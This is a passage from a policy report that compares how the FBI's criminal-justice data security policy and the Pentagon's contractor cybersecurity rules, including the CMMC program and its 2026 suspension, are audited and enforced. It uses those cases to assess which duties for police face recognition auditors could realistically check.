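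The requirements are mostly specific. Version 6.1 raised the minimum encryption key length from 128 to 256 bits and required agencies to confirm at least monthly, instead of quarterly, that they had installed software updates, according to the security company Specops Software. Auditors still assess departments against version 6.0, so they have some time to catch up.

### Audits and the loss of access

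The FBI and the state agencies audit data security every three years, as they do the use of the FBI's photo system. Auditors check that security controls exist and work, according to Police Chief's *CJIS Security Policy Modernization*. Auditors increasingly want records of routine work, such as reviews of who has access, rather than paperwork assembled for the visit, according to the police software vendor OpenFox's *2026 CJIS Audit Prep*.

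The FBI planned to start auditing against version 6.0 on October 1, 2025, but it didn't expect departments to meet every new requirement at once. The California Department of Justice's *2025-ISRS-001* (2025) told agencies to treat the three lower priority levels as a roadmap and work through them in order. Only failing to meet a top-level requirement can currently lead to sanctions, according to OpenFox.

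The most serious sanction is losing access to the databases. An officer who stopped a car would have no direct way to learn whether the driver was wanted or the car stolen, and staff booking a suspect couldn't compare the fingerprints with the national file. A department can replace a lost grant with local money, or do without, but it can't buy this information elsewhere. The threat also affects vendors, because a company that can't meet the policy has trouble selling records software or evidence storage to any police department. Vendors therefore tend to build the requirements into their standard products, so a town with 12 officers can get much the same encryption as Los Angeles.

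The FBI probably would not often cut off a whole department, because doing so would endanger officers and residents who had done nothing wrong. Grant offices hesitate to take money away for similar reasons. But the FBI or the state agency can take smaller steps, such as demanding a plan to fix the problem or suspending a single user. The FBI can also suspend a vendor's access until the vendor gives satisfactory assurances, and a department can often keep working while it finds a replacement.

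These rules cost departments money. *Police Chief* warns that some older systems can't meet the new requirements and will need major upgrades or replacement. The cost burdens a small department as much as the cost of an AI rule would, but the department can't avoid it by declining a grant.

### Misuse by people with valid passwords

Few audit results are public, so it is hard to say how many departments comply. Most known lapses involve authorized users who used the databases for the wrong reason.

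The Associated Press reported in 2016 that police employees across the country had searched confidential databases for information on romantic partners, neighbors, journalists and others. Such misuse led to more than 325 firings, suspensions and resignations between 2013 and 2015. In 2023 California agencies reported 7,275 violations of the rules on the state's police network, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department accounted for 6,789 of them because its staff had broken the rules by using the network for background checks on concealed-carry permit applicants.

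Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, looked up a license plate for money in what turned out to be an FBI sting. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that he had not broken the federal computer crime law he was charged under, because he was entitled to search the database. His password was valid and the system worked as designed, and only his reason for the search was improper.

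Auditors can find some of this misuse if the log gives a case number for every search. Suppose 2 percent of a department's searches are personal. An auditor who picks 50 searches at random has a 64 percent chance of including at least one personal search. If half of the personal searches have a plausible case number, the chance of picking one that looks wrong falls to about 40 percent. If the log has no field for a reason, the auditor has little to compare the searches with.

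Vendors have lost police data too. In June 2020 a transparency group published 269 gigabytes of files from more than 200 police departments, fusion centers and related organizations, which hackers had taken from a Texas company that hosted their websites. Much of it was bulletins and training material, which the FBI's rules may not have covered because they don't apply to everything a police department stores.

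### The Pentagon's flow-down clause

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, relied for years on a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. The clause protects controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical drawings of a weapon part. Contractors that held this information had until the end of 2017 to meet 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They must also report a cyberattack within 72 hours.

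It is a flow-down clause, so contractors must copy it into any subcontract that involves the protected information. The copy must include the paragraph with the flow-down instruction, so subcontractors have to pass the clause on in turn. If the information goes from an aircraft maker to a parts supplier and then to a machine shop, the machine shop should end up with the same duties as the aircraft maker.

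But for a long time the department mostly took companies at their word. The Washington Post reported in 2018 that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes of data on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor's unclassified network that January and February, weeks after the deadline. A 2019 audit by the department's inspector general found that a group of contractors had not consistently met the requirements, including basic ones such as strong passwords and a second proof of identity at login. The audit also found that contracting offices had no process for checking a company's network before awarding it a contract.

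From late 2020, companies had to give the department a score. A company scores 110 if it meets all 110 requirements and loses one, three or five points for each one it misses, so the lowest possible score is −203. A Massachusetts company called MORSECORP reported 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142. It didn't correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case.

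The MORSECORP case shows how long a false score could remain in place, even after the company heard it was wrong. But one company's score doesn't show how accurate the others were, and MORSECORP's may have been unusually far off. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, told the Pentagon that independent, in-person audits were "a fundamental necessity" for making contractors comply with the clause.

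### Outside assessment and its price

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was supposed to supply those audits. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) created the current version to confirm that contractors and subcontractors had put the required security measures in place. An earlier version reached only a pilot, which the department suspended in 2021, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2021).

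The program has three levels, according to the Department of War and SecurityWeek.

| Level | What the company holds | Requirements | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information that advanced hackers are likely to target | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

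A company must reach the required level before it can win the contract. Officials were to check its status in a government database during the purchase, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The requirement resembles a withholding condition in a grant. At level 2, a company that scores at least 88 can receive a conditional status if the requirements it misses are mostly minor, and then has 180 days to meet them.

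The department planned to introduce the program in four phases, each a year apart. Phase I began on November 10, 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. From November 10, 2026, Phase II would have generally required outside assessment for contracts with more sensitive information. Later phases would have added level 3 and then extended the program to all applicable contracts.

On July 13, 2026 the department suspended Phase II. Its memo cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and a severe shortage of assessors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Reassessing CMMC* (2026). In a companion memo, the department told officials to remove outside-assessment terms from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

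There were too few approved assessors. The Defense Department had estimated that about 76,000 businesses would need an outside assessment, at $104,670 to $117,768 each, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. Only about 100 assessors were approved, according to the Small Business Administration (SBA (2026)). If every business needed an assessment every three years, each assessor would have to finish about 250 a year, or roughly one every working day.

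Estimates of the cost to small firms differ widely. The SBA put the total at about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600, about two-thirds as much, for one that can assess itself. These figures are several times higher than the Department of War's, probably because the SBA counted the security work itself. The department's *CMMC FAQs* exclude the cost of security measures that older contracts already required.

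Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's summary of reporting by Federal News Network, describes 997 responses to the department's review, 509 of them from the defense industry. Companies often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and not knowing which information they had to protect. Some also complained about assessors' fees. Suspending outside assessments removes the fees but not the other costs of doing the work. A company that was never going to do the work it had promised saves that money too.

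Firms that comply can still reasonably complain about the cost. Suppose a machine shop earns $2 million a year from defense work and keeps 10 percent as profit. At the department's lower estimate, an assessment every three years would cost the shop about $35,000 a year, more than a sixth of that profit. Congress had been considering a $50 million grant program to help with these costs, according to Pillsbury, but the program would cover fewer than 480 assessments at that price.

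### Where the program stands in late 2026

The 110 requirements still apply, as do the self-assessments, the duty to report attacks and the threat of a False Claims Act case, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). The department also said it would carry out selected assessments itself. Contractors are therefore in roughly the same position as before the program, but with more paperwork and a somewhat greater chance of a government assessment.

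*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents to the review supported the pause, according to the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies. Davies argued that "Compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment records one moment and threats keep changing. She also pointed out that the program ignored the machinery on manufacturers' production lines. Both criticisms are sound, but they are reasons to check more often and more widely. Assessors asked how the government would prove that companies followed its rules, which Davies said "is still something that we need to resolve".

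In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued against loosening the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and has an interest in the outcome, also opposed loosening it but supported changes to cut duplicate paperwork. By the end of October, the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). One option was a narrower restart of Phase II, according to Hive Systems, but the department had not approved any of the options.

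Outside assessment never became a general requirement, so nobody knows how much it would have improved contractors' security. Its suspension shows that the outside check can disappear while the text of the security rules stays unchanged.

### What the two rules share

Both rules have a uniform written standard, a duty that repeats at each tier, some outside checks and a serious sanction. The JAG condition on face recognition is much weaker in all four respects.

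| | FBI data policy | Defense contractors, late 2026 | JAG face recognition condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A national list with priorities | 110 numbered requirements | "Appropriate and responsible" use |
| Next tier | Signed agreements and a standard addendum | The clause repeats in subcontracts | The state decides whether and how it applies |
| Outside check | State and FBI auditors, every three years | Selected government assessments | The Justice Department, if it asks |
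| Main sanction | Loss of access to the databases | Loss of contracts; False Claims Act liability | Loss of grant money |

The police and defense rules differ in who pays for the audits. Government auditors check police departments, so a department pays to prepare for the audit but not for the audit itself. Under Phase II, a defense contractor would have hired its own assessor. That made the price visible to every small firm and gave assessors some reason to keep their clients happy.

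The sanctions also differ in how easily someone can avoid them. A machine shop can stop bidding for defense work, and the SBA says some firms have left or considered leaving, but a police department can't really stop checking for wanted people. A strict AI rule for police would probably drive away more vendors than police departments, especially small vendors with other customers.

### Which AI duties an auditor could check

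The FBI's policy protects data from outsiders but does very little to protect the people the data describes. A face recognition company could encrypt every photo, screen every employee and pass every audit, and a detective could still use its product to arrest the wrong person.

Adding AI duties to an audit like the FBI's would help only if auditors could tell whether a department had met them. Encryption is easy to audit because two auditors who look at the same server will agree on whether it uses 256-bit keys, whatever case officers were working on. "Appropriate use" of a face match is harder to audit. Auditors might disagree about whether a search for a shoplifter was appropriate, and they would need to know a lot about the investigation to decide.

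Several AI duties are closer to encryption than to appropriate use.

| Duty | What an auditor would examine | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log every face search | The department's log, against the vendor's own count of searches | Searches that another agency ran as a favor |
| Test accuracy | A test report for the version now in use | Errors on blurry images, if the test used clear ones |
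| Delete photos on time | Any stored photo older than the limit | Screenshots and copies in case files |
| Have a person review each match | The reviewer's name, the time and the decision | Whether the reviewer really compared the faces |
| Reject poor images | What the software does with a deliberately bad photo | Bad photos that an officer edited first |
| Train users before they search | Training dates, against each user's first search | Whether the training changed anything |

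Logging comes first because auditors need the log to check nearly everything else. The FBI already has a model in its *CJIS Security Policy v5.9.4* (2023), which updated the rules on which events systems must log and what the records must contain. For a face search, a useful record, which few departments now keep, would include the officer, the case number, the probe photo, the candidates and what happened next.

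An auditor can check an accuracy test only if the standard specifies the details. The auditor can confirm that a report exists, that it covers the right version and that the error rate is below a limit. But the auditor shouldn't set that limit, because doing so means deciding how many mistakes are acceptable.

Human review is the duty that most easily becomes a formality. A log can show that an officer approved every match, but not whether the officer compared the faces. Review times help a little, since a reviewer who approves 400 matches at four seconds each probably isn't comparing them. A better test is to insert some wrong candidates and count how many the reviewer accepts. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags. A department would need to keep planted candidates out of real case files, which isn't difficult if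 the software labels them once the reviewer has decided.

The lead-only rule is somewhere in the middle for ease of checking. As usually worded, it requires an auditor to judge whether a detective relied on the match "alone". It would be much easier to check if detectives had to list the other evidence in the case file, with dates, before asking for a warrant, and if lineups didn't count as other evidence, as in Detroit's settlement. The auditor could then pick 30 warrants that followed a face search and read the files. If one in ten lacked other evidence, the auditor would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one such case. A blank entry would be obvious, though the auditor would still have to judge the quality of any evidence listed.

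Some duties can't go on a checklist because they depend on the facts and on people's values. Examples include whether a search was worth the intrusion, whether a neighborhood has too many cameras, and whether a detective kept an open mind after seeing the match. Judges decide the first question when police need a warrant, and city councils can decide the second. A checklist could even do harm if a department treated a clean audit as proof that its use of the technology was appropriate. Davies's warning about compliance and security also applies to compliance and fairness.

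State auditors already visit police departments, so they could check face search logs without a new institution, though they would need more staff time and some training. Legal authority is a harder problem, because the FBI can clearly set terms for searches of its own photos, but a search of a commercial gallery may never touch FBI data. The bureau would need a legal basis for making access to its criminal records depend on how a department runs such searches. A state might also argue that threatening to cut off databases it can't do without is coercion. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed for access to a federal service rather than a grant. The strength of the threat makes departments obey the data policy, but it would also make an AI rule backed by the same threat easier to challenge.
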